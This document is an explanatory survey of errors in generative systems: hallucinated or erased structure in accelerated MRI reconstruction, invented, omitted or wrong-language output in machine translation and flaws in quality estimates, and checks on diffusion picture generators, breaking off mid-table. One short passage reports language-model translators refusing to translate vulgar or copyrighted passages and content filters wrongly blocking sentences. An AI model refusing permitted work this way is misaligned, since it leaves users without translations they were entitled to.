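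Many designs alternate between a network that cleans up the image and a correction that adjusts the image to better match the measurements. One finalist in the 2020 fastMRI challenge repeated these two steps 10 times, and another repeated them 25 times. The correction only works on errors that affect y, so it can't remove a pattern that the network adds from the kernel, because that pattern doesn't change y.

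### Shorter scans, similar-looking images

Researchers at Facebook and New York University organised the fastMRI challenges to compare such methods on the same scans. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020) describes the first challenge, held in 2019, which used knee scans and had radiologists rank the best entries by overall image quality. Many entries did well at 4×, but at 8× all of them began to miss signs of disease.

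For the second challenge, the organisers released data from 7,299 brain scans but withheld the complete versions of 894. They scored each reconstruction against the complete scan with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Six radiologists then judged how well the three best-scoring entries in each category showed the patients' abnormalities.

| Test | Best average SSIM | Radiologists' comments |
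|---|---|---|
| 4×, same make of scanner as in training | 0.964 | little difference between the top three on some images |
| 8×, same make of scanner | 0.952 | several radiologists would accept none of the images |
| 4×, other makes of scanner | 0.940 | several radiologists would accept none of the images |

The last row is an example of distribution shift. The networks were trained on data from Siemens scanners, then given data from GE and Philips scanners. GE's scanners discard some extra samples before saving the data, and this small difference made many of the networks useless until their developers adapted them.

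Newer clinical comparisons are mostly favourable. In *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, radiologists compared network-based and conventional scans from routine neuroradiology examinations. Scan time fell by 51.6%, according to HealthManagement's *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality*. The radiologists had no significant preference between the two on artefacts (features produced by the imaging process), although the faster scans had vertical banding that the conventional ones lacked. The researchers saw no clear case of the faster scan hiding a disease. However, the radiologists often disagreed with one another, so their average rating is not very informative.

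AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that Altmann and colleagues compared accelerated and conventional MRI scans in 211 patients, 79 of whom had had a stroke. The two were interchangeable on most quality measures, and the accelerated scans scored higher for overall quality and diagnostic confidence. These results are encouraging, but 79 strokes are too few to rule out rare failures. Even if all 79 had been visible on the accelerated scans, the true share of strokes that do not show up on such scans could still be almost 4%.

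Ratings of image quality can also hide new errors. Hakim and colleagues, quoted in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026), tested the Siemens product Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was rated equal to or better than the standard scan's in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, yet 84.8% of them contained new artefacts. Most of these artefacts evidently bothered the raters little, but the accelerated scans also showed the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

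### Structure that appears or disappears

A hallucination in a scan is realistic structure that the measurements do not support. Muckley and colleagues show three examples from the 2020 challenge. At 4× acceleration, one network drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. At 8×, another drew a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid. A third added a false groove or vessel to the surface of the brain.

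The opposite failure is the loss of small structure that is really there. The radiologists in the challenge also saw the two failures together, when a network turned an abnormality into something that looked like a normal vessel or groove. A radiologist who sees a blurred patch can ask for another scan, but normal-looking anatomy gives no reason to do so. (Translation programs also invent text, and picture generators also leave out objects.)

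The flawed images had high SSIM scores. The score is an average over the whole image, and a detail of 10 × 10 pixels covers only 0.1% of a 320 × 320 image. But one team lost about 0.3 points for making the air around the head almost perfectly black, because the reference images contained noise there. SSIM was still useful for comparing whole images. In 16 of the 18 cases they judged, the radiologists gave the best average rank to the entry with the highest score.

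An unfamiliar scanner or an unusual patient makes hallucinations more likely. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), a review, names distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and new scans, as one cause. But the networks in the first two examples were reconstructing scans from the same make of scanner as their training data, so a change in the make of scanner cannot be the only cause.

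### Three tests of stability

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, published in *PNAS* in 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for both kinds of failure. Four were for MRI and two were for computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs an image from X-rays taken at many angles.

In the first test, an algorithm takes an image x and a network f and searches for a small change r to the image that makes the difference between f(Ax) and f(A(x + r)) as large as possible. In a variant, it changes the measurements directly. In the second test, the researchers inserted small but clearly visible details, such as playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they survived the reconstruction. In the third, they gave the networks more measurements than in training, which should improve the image.

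| Network | Training images | Tiny disturbance | Inserted details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | heart MRI | severe errors | preserved | better |
| AUTOMAP | brain MRI | severe errors | preserved | not possible |
| MRI-VN | knee MRI | severe errors | partly blurred | no improvement |
| DAGAN | brain MRI | not shown | badly blurred | worse |
| Med 50 | medical CT | moderate errors | not shown | worse |
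| Ell 50 | CT of ellipses | not shown | erased | worse |

The largest disturbances distorted Deep MRI's output so badly that any doctor would have rejected it. The smallest one was more worrying because it was invisible to the eye but caused false structure that looked as if it could be real. To test AUTOMAP, the researchers added a heart symbol to a brain scan and disturbed the measurements more and more strongly. The heart faded until it disappeared, while the rest of the image looked like an ordinary noisy scan.

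Ell 50 was trained only on pictures of ellipses, which may mostly explain why it failed to reproduce letters. But Deep MRI reproduced letters and card symbols well, even though its training data included neither.

### Two images with the same measurements

Some of these errors would remain even with a perfect network. Suppose two images x and x′ give identical measurements. A reconstruction method receives only the measurements, so it returns the same output z for both. Write ||x − x′|| for the distance between the two images. Going from x to x′ by way of z cannot be shorter than going directly:

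||x − x′|| ≤ ||x − z|| + ||z − x′||

The two terms on the right are the method's errors on the two images. They sum to at least ||x − x′||, so one of them must be at least half that distance.

In the earlier example of two pixels whose brightness is known only to add up to 10, the images (5, 5) and (9, 1) are about 5.7 apart, so every method is off by at least 2.8 on one of them. The average, (7, 3), is off by exactly that much on both. In a scan, the average of an image with a cyst and one without would show the cyst at half strength, which is unrealistic whether or not the patient has a cyst. A method that returns one of the two realistic images is off by the full distance between them when the other is correct.

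Iagaru and colleagues tested whether such pairs exist for real anatomy. They took a detail from one brain scan, such as a cyst of the pineal gland, kept only the part that is invisible to the scanner at 8×, and blended it into another patient's scan. The result looked realistic and had almost the same measurements as that patient's original scan. A standard network produced practically the same image from both sets of measurements, and neither image showed the cyst. If the patient had that cyst, the radiologist would not see it. They could also add and remove blood vessels this way.

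It did not work as well with a larger mass. Much of the mass affected the measurements, so the invisible part looked very different from the original. The experiment also simulated a scanner with only one coil. A hospital's scanner has several, which together measure more, so fewer details would be invisible to it.

The researchers then replaced the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the brain, in 2,000 scans and kept the 1,686 pairs that passed their checks. The larger of the network's two errors on each pair was rarely as low as half the distance between the two scans, but it was of the same order of magnitude. This suggests that much of the error comes from missing information, and that a better network could remove only some of the error.

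In another experiment, Iagaru and colleagues trained a different kind of network to sharpen blurred pictures of handwritten digits. Without noise, no two digits in the data had identical measurements, and the network produced no hallucinations in 100 test pictures. With noise, it produced some, and they became more frequent and more severe as the noise increased.

### Accuracy against stability

Measurements of different images are rarely exactly identical, but they can be very close. Suppose the measurements of x and x′ differ by η, and a method Ψ reconstructs both images with an error of at most ε. Going from x to x′ by way of the two outputs gives:

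||x − x′|| ≤ ε + ||Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)|| + ε

The two outputs therefore differ by at least ||x − x′|| − 2ε, although the data differ by only η. Per unit of change in the data, the output must change by at least:

(||x − x′|| − 2ε) ÷ η

If the images are 1 apart, the method recovers each to within ε = 0.1, and their measurements are η = 0.01 apart, then the output changes by at least 0.8 ÷ 0.01 = 80 units per unit of change in the data. Noise of size 0.01 in the wrong direction could then replace one image almost completely with the other. Keeping this factor down to 10 would mean an error of at least 0.45 on one of the images, nearly as bad as the minimum of 0.5 with identical measurements. If the measurements were 0.5 apart instead, the factor would need to be only 1.6, and the method could be both accurate and stable.

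Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) analyse this trade-off in *The troublesome kernel*. The trade-off may help explain why Deep MRI and AUTOMAP, which preserved the inserted details best, reacted so badly to tiny disturbances. Ordinary training pushes a network towards instability because it minimises error on the training images without penalising sensitivity to noise.

A stable method can also hallucinate. Gottschling and colleagues consider a detail that changes the measurements by at most δ. Suppose a method reconstructs an image with this detail to within δ, and its output changes by at most L times any change in the measurements. Given measurements of the same image without the detail, even with noise of size δ, the method will produce an output within (1 + 2L)δ of the image with the detail. For δ = 0.01 and L = 10, this bound is 0.21, so most of a detail of size 1 would appear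 in the scan of a patient who doesn't have it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to reconstruct a brain scan with two artificial details, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse. The simulated measurements, a fifth of the full number, contained clear traces of the thumb but none of the Mickey Mouse. When the network received measurements of the same brain without either detail, it left out the thumb but still drew the Mickey Mouse.

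### Are older methods safer?

Antun and colleagues also gave the disturbed data to compressed sensing methods, which were unaffected. But they had designed each disturbance to mislead a network, so the comparison favoured compressed sensing. *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks* (Genzel and colleagues, 2020) and *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani and colleagues, 2021) tested both networks and classical methods against worst-case disturbances, and found them comparably sensitive.

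Gottschling and colleagues accept that classical methods can also be unstable, though arguably with less dramatic effects. They cite other work in which classical methods withstood worst-case noise, and suggest that stability depends on how a method is implemented. High acceleration may also explain part of the instability that Darestani and colleagues found, because it makes the problem itself more sensitive to noise.

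The replies are strong evidence that instability is not a special defect of neural networks. They don't weaken the limit, whose derivation applies to any method, or explain the false vessels in the fastMRI challenge, which appeared without anyone searching for a harmful disturbance. Networks and classical methods also still differ, because classical methods normally give better images with more measurements, while three of the six networks that Antun and colleagues tested gave worse ones.

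It is less clear how often harmful noise occurs by chance. Gottschling and colleagues prove that random noise causes such errors with a probability above zero, but that probability could be extremely small. In one of their examples, ordinary random noise made Deep MRI remove a feature from an image. Antun and colleagues acknowledge that large statistical tests might show the errors to be infrequent.

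A network can also give up some accuracy to become more stable. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high. The lower accuracy could hide faint details from a radiologist.

### Marking doubtful regions

Hallucinations are not entirely avoidable, according to *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025), but software can warn radiologists where they are likely. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes a method that estimates a range of plausible values for each pixel and uses complete scans to calibrate the ranges. Wide ranges mark doubtful regions. Maps of the range widths agreed well with the actual errors in size and location, and highlighted diseased regions and failed reconstructions that simpler measures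 of uncertainty missed.

Such a map helps a radiologist decide where to look again, but it doesn't show whether a particular vessel in a doubtful region is real. The ranges were also wider where there was disease, so the radiologist can't disregard the doubtful parts of the image.

Another approach is to check the finished image against the measurements. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) does this for CT by drawing several candidate images from a generative model and rejecting those that are statistically inconsistent with the data, however plausible they look. This detects reconstructions that contradict the measurements, but it cannot detect an invented detail from the kernel, because the image fits the data equally well with or without it.

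Iagaru and colleagues' blending procedure can test that case. If a radiologist doubts a cyst, the software replaces it with healthy tissue from another scan, changing only what the scanner could not measure. If the new image looks realistic, the measurements can't show whether the cyst exists. If traces of the cyst remain and the image looks wrong, the measurements support the cyst's existence. Someone has to choose the region and judge the result, which would take too long for every part of every scan. Iagaru and colleagues also tried to find ambiguous pairs automatically among more than 16,500 brain images, but no two images had similar enough measurements. The method therefore helps only when someone already suspects a specific error.

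Only more measurements can reduce the ambiguity itself. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) proposes using the estimated uncertainty during the scan to decide when to stop, so that the scanner runs longer only for patients whose images are still uncertain. This depends on the estimate being right, since a wrong image with low estimated uncertainty would end the scan too early.

Radiologists can also compare several kinds of image from the same examination. In two of Hakim and colleagues' patients, the accelerated scan showed new spots in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease, but other images, including detailed 3D ones, confirmed there were no lesions. Some staff at the hospital that halved its scan times prefer to combine accelerated and conventional scans, because acceleration could in theory hide signs of disease.

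## Machine translation that departs from the source

People often use machine translation because they cannot read one of the two languages, so they cannot check the output against the source, and an invented phrase can look normal to them. Older neural translation programs sometimes produced garbled or endlessly repeated words, which made their errors easy to spot. Large language models, general-purpose programs that produce text by predicting one word after another, now do much of the same work. Vasileva and Sim, who work for the commercial translation provider Language Weaver, report in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) that the models' unwanted additions are often fluent and therefore harder to notice.

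### Why the most probable translation can be empty

A translation network scores a translation by multiplying the probabilities of its words and of a marker that ends the text, so every extra word lowers the score. The empty translation contains only the marker, which is why it scored highest for more than half of the sentences in Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search.

The empty translation can be the most probable output even if the network's probabilities are sensible. Suppose a sentence has ten places where either of two wordings would be equally good, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 good translations. If the network splits 99% of the probability evenly among these and gives the empty translation the remaining 1%, each good translation has a probability of only about 0.1%. A random draw would give a good translation 99% of the time, but a search for the most probable output would return the empty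 translation.

Beam search avoids the empty translation by accident. At the first step, it compares the empty translation only with one-word beginnings. If ten of those are more probable, a search that keeps ten candidates drops the empty translation before further words lower the probabilities of the longer ones.

A wider search therefore doesn't help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne kept 100 candidates instead of ten, beam search took ten times as long, but the share of sentences for which it missed the highest-scored translation fell only from 57.7% to 53.6%. The translations also got worse because they became too short. The problem was worst for long sentences. The network's highest-scored translation was empty for almost all source sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

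Forbidding very short outputs did not solve the problem. When the researchers required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the highest-scored ones were still only 30% to 50% as long. They then limited the exact search to translations as long as the one beam search had found. On the roughly half of the test sentences for which this was feasible, both searches scored 37.0 BLEU, so once the length was right, the remaining search errors made no difference to quality. Dividing a translation's log probability by its number of words, a common remedy, raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU on the same sentences, still slightly below ordinary beam search.

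Large language models also calculate a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but an empty output may not be their most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne tested translation networks from around 2018, and training a model to follow instructions could make an immediate ending very improbable. It would have to be extremely improbable for an empty output to rank below a long translation. If a model gives each word of a 500-word translation a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 3.5 × 10^−49, and an empty output with any higher probability would rank above it.

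This does little harm in practice, because these programs normally pick or sample one word at a time rather than searching for the most probable text. But it means a more thorough search can't be relied on to improve them, and the raw probability of a translation is a poor measure of its quality.

### Scores from human judges

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) hosts the main public comparison of translation systems every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an evaluation of 60 systems on texts chosen to be difficult. Professional annotators judged translations in half of the 30 language pairs. For most of these pairs, they marked the errors in each translation and scored it from 0 to 100.

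*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the human scores from the 2026 round, in which the team had its own entry. The table gives the average for six of the strongest systems (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, TRIVE, Wayfinder, Lumen and UvA-MT), calculated from the published gaps between them and the team's entry. It leaves out five language pairs with few annotated documents.

| Translation | Six strong systems | Kanojia and colleagues' entry |
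|---|---|---|
| English to Japanese | 88.5 | 79.0 |
| English to Ukrainian | 84.6 | 78.9 |
| English to Thai | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| English to Indonesian | 82.6 | 74.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| English to Armenian | 82.2 | 81.0 |
| English to Russian | 81.6 | 72.4 |
| English to Kazakh | 81.5 | 78.4 |
| English to Estonian | 80.3 | 77.1 |
| English to Belarusian | 76.5 | 67.5 |
| Chinese to Japanese | 75.6 | 72.9 |

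The rows are only roughly comparable, because the annotators and the mix of texts differ between language pairs. English to German, one of the omitted pairs, averages only about 69, even though German is a well-studied language.

Human translations written from scratch had the highest average score of all entries. Machine translations that people had corrected ranked second when every document counted equally, but eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every segment counted equally. The best systems are therefore close to human quality by this measure, at least for written text. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents, but 74.7 on documents that came with a video or screenshots. Many of the documents in this second group were automatic transcripts of speech.

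Such averages can hide differences between systems. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined eight systems that WMT's scores had sorted into only two distinguishable groups, one containing seven systems. When the researchers ran the same scoring method themselves, it separated the systems into six groups, and a more detailed method separated them into seven. The detailed method's accuracy scores also put machine systems ahead of the human translation. Rankings changed with the method, so a claim that machines have overtaken human translators depends on what the judges count.

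### Six kinds of departure

A bad translation can be clumsy and still faithful. The following errors change what the reader learns:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Detached output | Instead of translating a sentence with a swear word, the model apologises and offers to translate a politer version |
| Repetition | The output repeats the Italian word "aspetta" ("wait") over and over |
| Omission | "Take one tablet at night with food" loses "with food" |
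| Added content | "Its nuclear and ballistic missile program" becomes North Korea's program in Dutch |
| Wrong language | A text for Kazakh readers comes out in Russian |
| Reversed meaning | "You should not stop taking these tablets" becomes "Sie sollten diese Tabletten absetzen", which tells a German patient to stop |

The first, second and fourth examples come from Vasileva and Sim, and the fifth from Kanojia and colleagues. The other two are invented. In the last one, the German is missing only the word "nicht" ("not").

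Detached output, repetition and added content are all hallucinations. Guerreiro and colleagues studied them in older translation networks in 2023, and Vasileva and Sim reuse some of the data. Of 3,415 annotated translations between German and English, 380 (11%) were repetitive or had little or nothing to do with the source. The collection focused on faulty translations, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower.

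Language models add new kinds of hallucination. They refuse to translate vulgar, threatening or copyrighted passages, open with phrases such as "Certainly!" or comment on their choices. One model, asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese, output a note that a fraction needs no translation and then translated it. A person notices this at once, but software that posts translations directly to a website may publish the comment too.

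Extra words are not always wrong, since a good human translator may spell out an acronym or explain a custom that foreign readers won't know. Vasileva and Sim therefore treat additions of a few plausible words as the hardest to detect. In the Dutch example, "North Korea" may well be correct, but the name was not in the source, and in a diplomatic text it could matter that the speaker avoided naming the country.

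Hallucination rates vary greatly between models. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on about 900 sentences per language. They counted all unfaithful outputs as hallucinations, including empty outputs, refusals and text in an unexpected language. The rate was 19% for translations from English into Chinese and 42% for those into Arabic. Another language model judged the outputs, so the exact figures are uncertain.

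Many of these failures apparently happened because the model never started translating. Wu and colleagues used a tool that separates a network's internal signals into thousands of features, and looked for features that are active whenever the model is asked to translate. Doubling the strength of one such feature lowered the hallucination rate from 19% to 10% for Chinese and from 42% to 29% for Arabic. Switching off a group of them raised the rate for Chinese by 48 percentage points. The researchers had found the features using only Chinese examples, so the improvement in Arabic suggests that the features relate to translation in general rather than to one language. However, more than half of the hallucinations remained after the doubling, and the features do not carry over to models from other families.

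Larger models make these mistakes too. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) found that GPT-5's most common errors were wrong words, untranslated source words, and omissions. The test sentences came from a formal grammar, so the results show what kinds of error the model can make but not how often it makes them in ordinary text.

### Languages that matter in a crisis

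Errors are concentrated in languages with little training data, and an epidemic or earthquake can suddenly make those languages important. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on sentences related to the COVID-19 pandemic. The sentences exist in English and 36 other languages, many of which aid organisations had requested. The researchers called translations usable if they scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, which measures overlap with a human translation in words and letters.

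For widely used languages such as Arabic and Indonesian, all the systems translated well by these scores. For languages with few resources, Google scored best in most cases, and the language models were generally not competitive. Some systems scored below 5 BLEU when translating into languages such as Dinka, which is spoken in South Sudan. Bansal and colleagues treat such low scores from language models as a sign of hallucination.

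A language model accepts a request for almost any language, so the researchers had to determine which languages each model supported. They counted blank outputs, refusals, repetitions and text in the wrong language as failures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini always wrote Sorani Kurdish when asked for Kurmanji, another variety of Kurdish. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed for all 36 languages, but passing means only that it produced translations, which may have been wrong. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some sentences.

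Almost everywhere, translations into English were much better than translations from it. An aid agency can therefore understand a population's messages better than the population can understand the agency's warnings.

One test is not enough to choose a translation system. When translating from English, Microsoft's scores fell for almost every language between 2023 and 2025, then mostly recovered in 2026, while its scores for Tagalog and Somali got much worse. Google was better for most languages, but Microsoft was 28 BLEU points ahead of every other system for Lingala.

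The test sentences have been public since 2020, and the researchers suspect that some systems scored above 55 BLEU because they had been trained on them. Measures of overlap also give lower scores to good translations that use different words from the reference translation. Two of the language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are small, cheap versions, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well those companies' best models translate.

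### Detecting errors from probabilities

All the scores so far relied on human judges or a human translation. Someone who has just translated a new letter by machine has neither, so a check can use only the source, the output and any information available from the program.

The simplest check uses the program's own probabilities. Dividing the logarithm of a translation's total probability by its number of words gives an average that doesn't penalize longer translations. A low average means the program was choosing among many options with low probabilities, which often happens when the output is no longer based on the source. According to Vasileva and Sim, Guerreiro and colleagues found this the best detector overall for older translation networks. It worked less well on translations that were still partly based on the source.

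Averaging can hide a single improbable word. Suppose each word in a 20-word translation has a probability of 0.8. Replacing one with an invented word that has a probability of 0.05 lowers the average probability per word (the geometric mean) only from 0.80 to 0.70. A correct translation of an awkward sentence, in which every word has a probability of 0.65, would score lower. A fluent addition such as "North Korea's" may not even have a low probability, since it fits so well. Once a text has repeated a word many times, another repetition can be very probable, so a repetitive output may get a high average.

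Another approach is to link each word of the translation to words in the source and raise an alarm if several words in a row have no match. Vasileva and Sim set the limit at two or three words, because single unmatched words also occur in good translations. Their check therefore misses any one-word addition. It also would not detect that a translation had left out a "not", because it looks for unmatched words in the translation, not in the source.

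### Learned quality estimates

Quality estimation uses a second network that reads the source and the translation and predicts the score a human judge would give. Kanojia and colleagues compared three such networks, MetricX-24, CometKiwi-XL and xCOMET-XL, with human judgments from 2025. When two translations of the same text differed in quality, the networks picked the one people preferred only 56% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did much better at the easier task of separating usable translations from broken ones.

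Quality estimates are also poor at locating errors. xCOMET marked 6.77 errors per paragraph where human annotators marked 0.72. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) scored how closely marked errors matched a human annotator's, with 100 meaning that both marked exactly the same words. Automatic judges built on language models scored between 27 and about 36, and even a second human scored only 45.5.

Kanojia and colleagues then discovered a much stranger error. They wanted to produce reference translations for WMT's 2026 test without human translators. For each of 3,277 documents, seven models produced up to 26 candidate translations, and the software kept the one with the best combined rank on two of the quality estimates. A program that identifies languages found that 154 of the chosen documents were in the wrong language. (Nine were false alarms, because the program confused Indonesian with Malay.)

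The errors were concentrated in a few languages. Of the 198 documents for Kazakh readers, 54 were in the wrong language, nearly always Russian. For Belarusian readers, 63 of 198 were in the wrong language, mostly Ukrainian. Kazakh and Belarusian have neighbouring languages with far more training data, and a fluent Russian translation of the English source can get a high score from a network that rates meaning and fluency but does not check the language.

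Agreement between translations made a poor safeguard. When the software chose among its top three candidates by how similar they were, 87 documents were still in the wrong language, because several Russian candidates supported one another. The solution was to subtract a penalty from each candidate's score:

adjusted score = z − 3p

Here z is how many standard deviations the candidate's quality estimate lies above the average for that document, and p is the language identifier's confidence that the candidate is in the wrong language (zero if it detects the right one). Suppose a Russian candidate has a z of 1.5 and the best Kazakh one has 1.4. If the identifier is 99% sure that the first is Russian, its score drops to 1.5 − 2.97 = −1.47, and the Kazakh candidate is chosen.

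The penalty reduced the count to zero, but the same identifier did the counting, so the count would miss mix-ups between languages it confuses. The identifier also penalised correct Indonesian translations that it misclassified as Malay.

Human judges later found problems besides wrong languages. Where the software had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, its output scored within about two points of the six strong systems. Where it had kept one by a smaller open model, its output scored 14 to 17 points below them. Those documents were no harder to translate, since Gemini's own entry scored almost the same on both sets. Google's open model TranslateGemma had the highest average MetricX rating, but the judges gave its selected translations only 54 points, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's.

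This resembles what happened with exact search. Any learned score overrates some outputs, and picking the highest-scored of 26 candidates is likely to select one of them. Adding more candidates makes this more likely. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* of a related effect in competitions, where automatic rankings may favour systems that already use quality estimates to choose their output.

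A quality estimate can still be useful for comparing whole systems, because many small errors average out. Scoring 30 systems against Kanojia and colleagues' selected translations ranked them in nearly the same order as human judges did, and human references did no better. But automatic judges can be wrong about an entire group of translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked translations that people wrote from scratch in the middle, behind a dozen systems on average. Such translations came first in Kanojia and colleagues' analysis of the human scores. The gap is large enough to matter even though the two rankings cover partly different languages.

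### Errors that change the message

For a patient or a court, a translation that reverses one instruction is worse than one with ten clumsy sentences. Critical-error detection ignores style and checks only whether a translation seriously changes the meaning. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested such detection on English sentences and their German translations.

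As with a rare illness, plain accuracy is misleading here. In one of the test sets, about 55 in 1,000 translations contained a critical error. A detector that approves everything makes 55 mistakes, and so does one that catches 40 of the errors and raises 40 false alarms. Chopra and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient. With TP for errors caught, FN for errors missed, FP for false alarms and TN for correct approvals, it is:

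(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector gets 1, and a useless one gets about 0. The second detector in the example gets 0.58, while the first counts as 0. The researchers obtained these results:

| Detector | WMT 2021 | WMT 2022 | Artificial errors, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large, an older type of network | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, instructions only | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
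| GPT-4o-mini, instructions only | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with extra training | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The results in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because people or programs inserted those errors on purpose and half of the sentences contained one. In the 2021 data, where the changes in meaning were subtler, no detector scored above 0.51, which is not good enough to accept a translation without someone reading it.

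Extra training helped most on the 2022 data. About nine tenths of the 171,511 training examples came from that collection, so the network may partly have learned how its annotators labelled errors. Using the detectors on a hospital's letters would be a distribution shift. Chopra and colleagues tested only one language pair, with plenty of data for both languages, so their results are no evidence that the detectors would work for a language with little data, such as Dinka. The language models they used were not the newest, and current models might do better on the subtle cases.

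### Translating back

A sender who cannot read the translation can have a program translate it back, then compare the result with the original. If the German patient's letter comes back as "You should stop taking these tablets", the mistake is obvious. The method also reveals missing and added content, and it needs neither a reference translation nor the program's probabilities.

But translating the text back can hide an error in the first translation. Suppose an instruction to stick a medicine patch on the upper arm becomes "Kleben Sie den Flicken auf den Oberarm". A "Flicken" is a piece of cloth for mending trousers, so the sentence would puzzle a German patient. Translated back, it reads "Stick the patch on your upper arm", which looks perfect. A text in the wrong language can also come back as flawless English, so the sender would not learn that a Kazakh reader had received Russian. The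 second translation can also introduce its own errors, which make a good first translation look bad.

Patients are in a worse position than senders because they usually see only the translation, so they have only its grammar and style to judge it by. The sentence telling them to stop taking their tablets is in good German, and the advice is plausible because doctors often stop a treatment. Readers are more likely to question a broken sentence than a wrong one that reads well, so greater fluency can make the remaining errors more dangerous.

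Mehandru and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared quality estimates with back-translation in a realistic setting, where physicians decided whether to give patients machine translations of emergency department discharge instructions. Quality estimates helped the physicians judge more appropriately when to rely on a translation. Back-translation helped them find more of the clinically harmful errors, many of which the quality estimates missed. This is probably because physicians who read the instructions in English can use their medical knowledge to spot dangerous advice, while a quality estimate is only a rating of the translation as a whole.

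## Generated pictures and stories

A translation can be compared with its source text, but thousands of different pictures would satisfy a request for three pink pigs jumping over a sheep. A program that makes pictures or stories can still go wrong in three ways. Its output can fail to match the request, for example by showing four pigs. It can give nearly the same picture or story to everyone who asks. It can also copy a work from its training data.

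Anyone who knows the request can tell when a single output doesn't follow it. Noticing that outputs are too similar to one another requires comparing many of them, and each may be excellent on its own. To recognize a single output as a copy, a person must know the original or be able to search for it.

### How a diffusion model draws

Many picture generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, describe them as nothing more than image denoisers. Training takes a picture x and mixes it with random noise ε:

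noisy picture = √a × x + √(1 − a) × ε

The number a sets the amount of noise. At a = 1 the picture is clean, and at a = 0 only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level and predicts the noise ε. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted noise and ε.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the noise at that pixel is −0.5 and a is 0.64. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.34. A network that predicts the noise as −0.5 can recover the original brightness, since (0.34 + 0.30) ÷ 0.8 = 0.8.

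To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it, the program removes a little of that noise, and these two steps repeat until a clean picture remains. A different random start leads to a different picture.

A second network converts text into a list of numbers for the denoiser. During training, the text is each picture's caption, so the denoiser learns what to expect in a picture of pigs. Afterwards, the text is the user's request. A picture generator is supposed to invent detail, whereas in an MRI scan, realistic detail that the measurements do not support is an error. The training loss only measures how well the denoiser predicts noise, so a denoiser can do well on it and still draw the wrong number of pigs.

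### Checking counts, colours and positions

*GenEval* (2023) is a popular test of whether generated pictures match the text prompts that requested them. It has 553 short prompts about single objects, pairs of objects, colours, counts from two to four, and positions such as "left of". It checks each picture with an object detector, a network that finds and outlines objects. The software counts the outlines to check a count and compares their coordinates to check a position. A second network picks the colour that best matches each outlined object.

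The hardest colour prompts test attribute binding, which means giving each property to the right object. For "a brown dog and a black cat", a picture of a black dog and a brown cat has the right animals and colours but puts the colours on the wrong animals.

When the test came out, its scoring software agreed with human annotators on 83% of pictures, while two annotators agreed with each other on 88%. Some of the software's mistakes come from its rules. For example, if a picture correctly shows a suitcase under a table, the two outlines overlap so much that the software will probably mark the position as wrong.

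A prompt with negation, such as "a street with no cars", needs the opposite check, in which the picture passes only if the detector finds no car. If the detector overlooks a car, a picture that should fail will pass. The test's six categories do not include negation, and neither do the prompt templates of its 2025 successor. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples in which EvalMuse, a judge trained on 40,000 human ratings, has trouble with negation and counting. The paper promotes a rival judge, so its examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

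### How a judge drifts away from people

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people re-examine the original test's pictures from eight generators of different ages. Three people looked at each picture, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt. The table gives seven of the generators, roughly from oldest to newest:

| Picture generator | Correct according to the detector | Correct according to people |
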